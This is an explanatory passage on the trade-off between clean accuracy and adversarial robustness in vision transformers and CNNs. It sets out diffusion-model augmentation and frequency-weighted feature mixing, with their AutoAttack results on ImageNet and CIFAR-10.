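The most direct test of the trade-off is how much clean accuracy a ViT loses when it becomes robust to strong attacks. Huang and colleagues reduced that loss with a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step. They used it to generate four million extra training images, and they trained the ViT to produce features that resembled the diffusion model's internal features even when the input was under attack.

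The table gives the accuracy of a ViT-B/16 on ImageNet after adversarial training with perturbations of up to 4/255, in per cent.

| Help from the diffusion model | Clean | AutoAttack, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.8 | 51.6 |
| Features | 76.2 | 53.0 |
| Extra images | 74.7 | 54.9 |
| Both | 76.9 | 55.5 |

Each addition raised both kinds of accuracy, so the original model had not reached the limit of what is possible. The trade-off remains, though. The best of these models started from a strong pre-trained model but is still about five points less accurate on clean images than Bai and colleagues' ordinary ViT-B.

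With 50 million generated images, a ViT-B reached 95.1 per cent clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 72.0 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. Ilyas and colleagues obtained about the same clean accuracy, 95.3 per cent, with ordinary training. The architectures and amounts of data differ, but the result shows that a model can be robust to a strong attack and still reach a clean accuracy that was typical of non-robust models.

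Reducing the influence of high frequencies inside a network can also cost less than removing them from the image. Bu, Huang and Cui (2023), in *Towards Building More Robust Models with Frequency Bias*, note that filtering the input had lowered clean accuracy by 4 to 5 points in earlier work, because the network can never recover the lost detail. They instead split a CNN's internal feature maps into low and high frequencies and recombined them as

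α · (low-frequency part) + (1 − α) · (high-frequency part)

where the network learns a value of α between 0.5 and 1 for each feature map. Added to standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10, this raised the clean accuracy of a large ResNet from 85.3 to 86.0 per cent and its accuracy under AutoAttack from 51.4 to 51.9 per cent. In a ResNet-18, accuracy under AutoAttack rose by 1.8 points but clean accuracy fell by 2.2. The same change in frequencies can thus involve a trade-off in one network and none in another.

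### When the trade-off holds

A trade-off between clean accuracy and accuracy under attack is unavoidable only if some images can be classified correctly solely from patterns that the attacker can reverse. It is unknown whether ImageNet contains such images at a given perturbation radius, because nobody can list every pattern a better model might use. Improvements in adversarial training show that at least part of the measured trade-off came from the models and the amount of data.

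The trade-off appears most reliably after standard training on large datasets, as in Shao and colleagues' comparison of convolution-transformer hybrids with plain ViTs. But with adversarial training, a convolutional stem raised accuracy on both clean and adversarial images.

How much high-frequency content a ViT uses is a poor guide to how well it generalises. The strength of the patterns matters for resisting attacks, while generalising to new kinds of images depends on whether those patterns still appear with the object. A frequency shortcut can withstand small attacks and still fail on drawings. HAT improved results on photographs and sketches, but there is no evidence of how it affects robustness to strong attacks.
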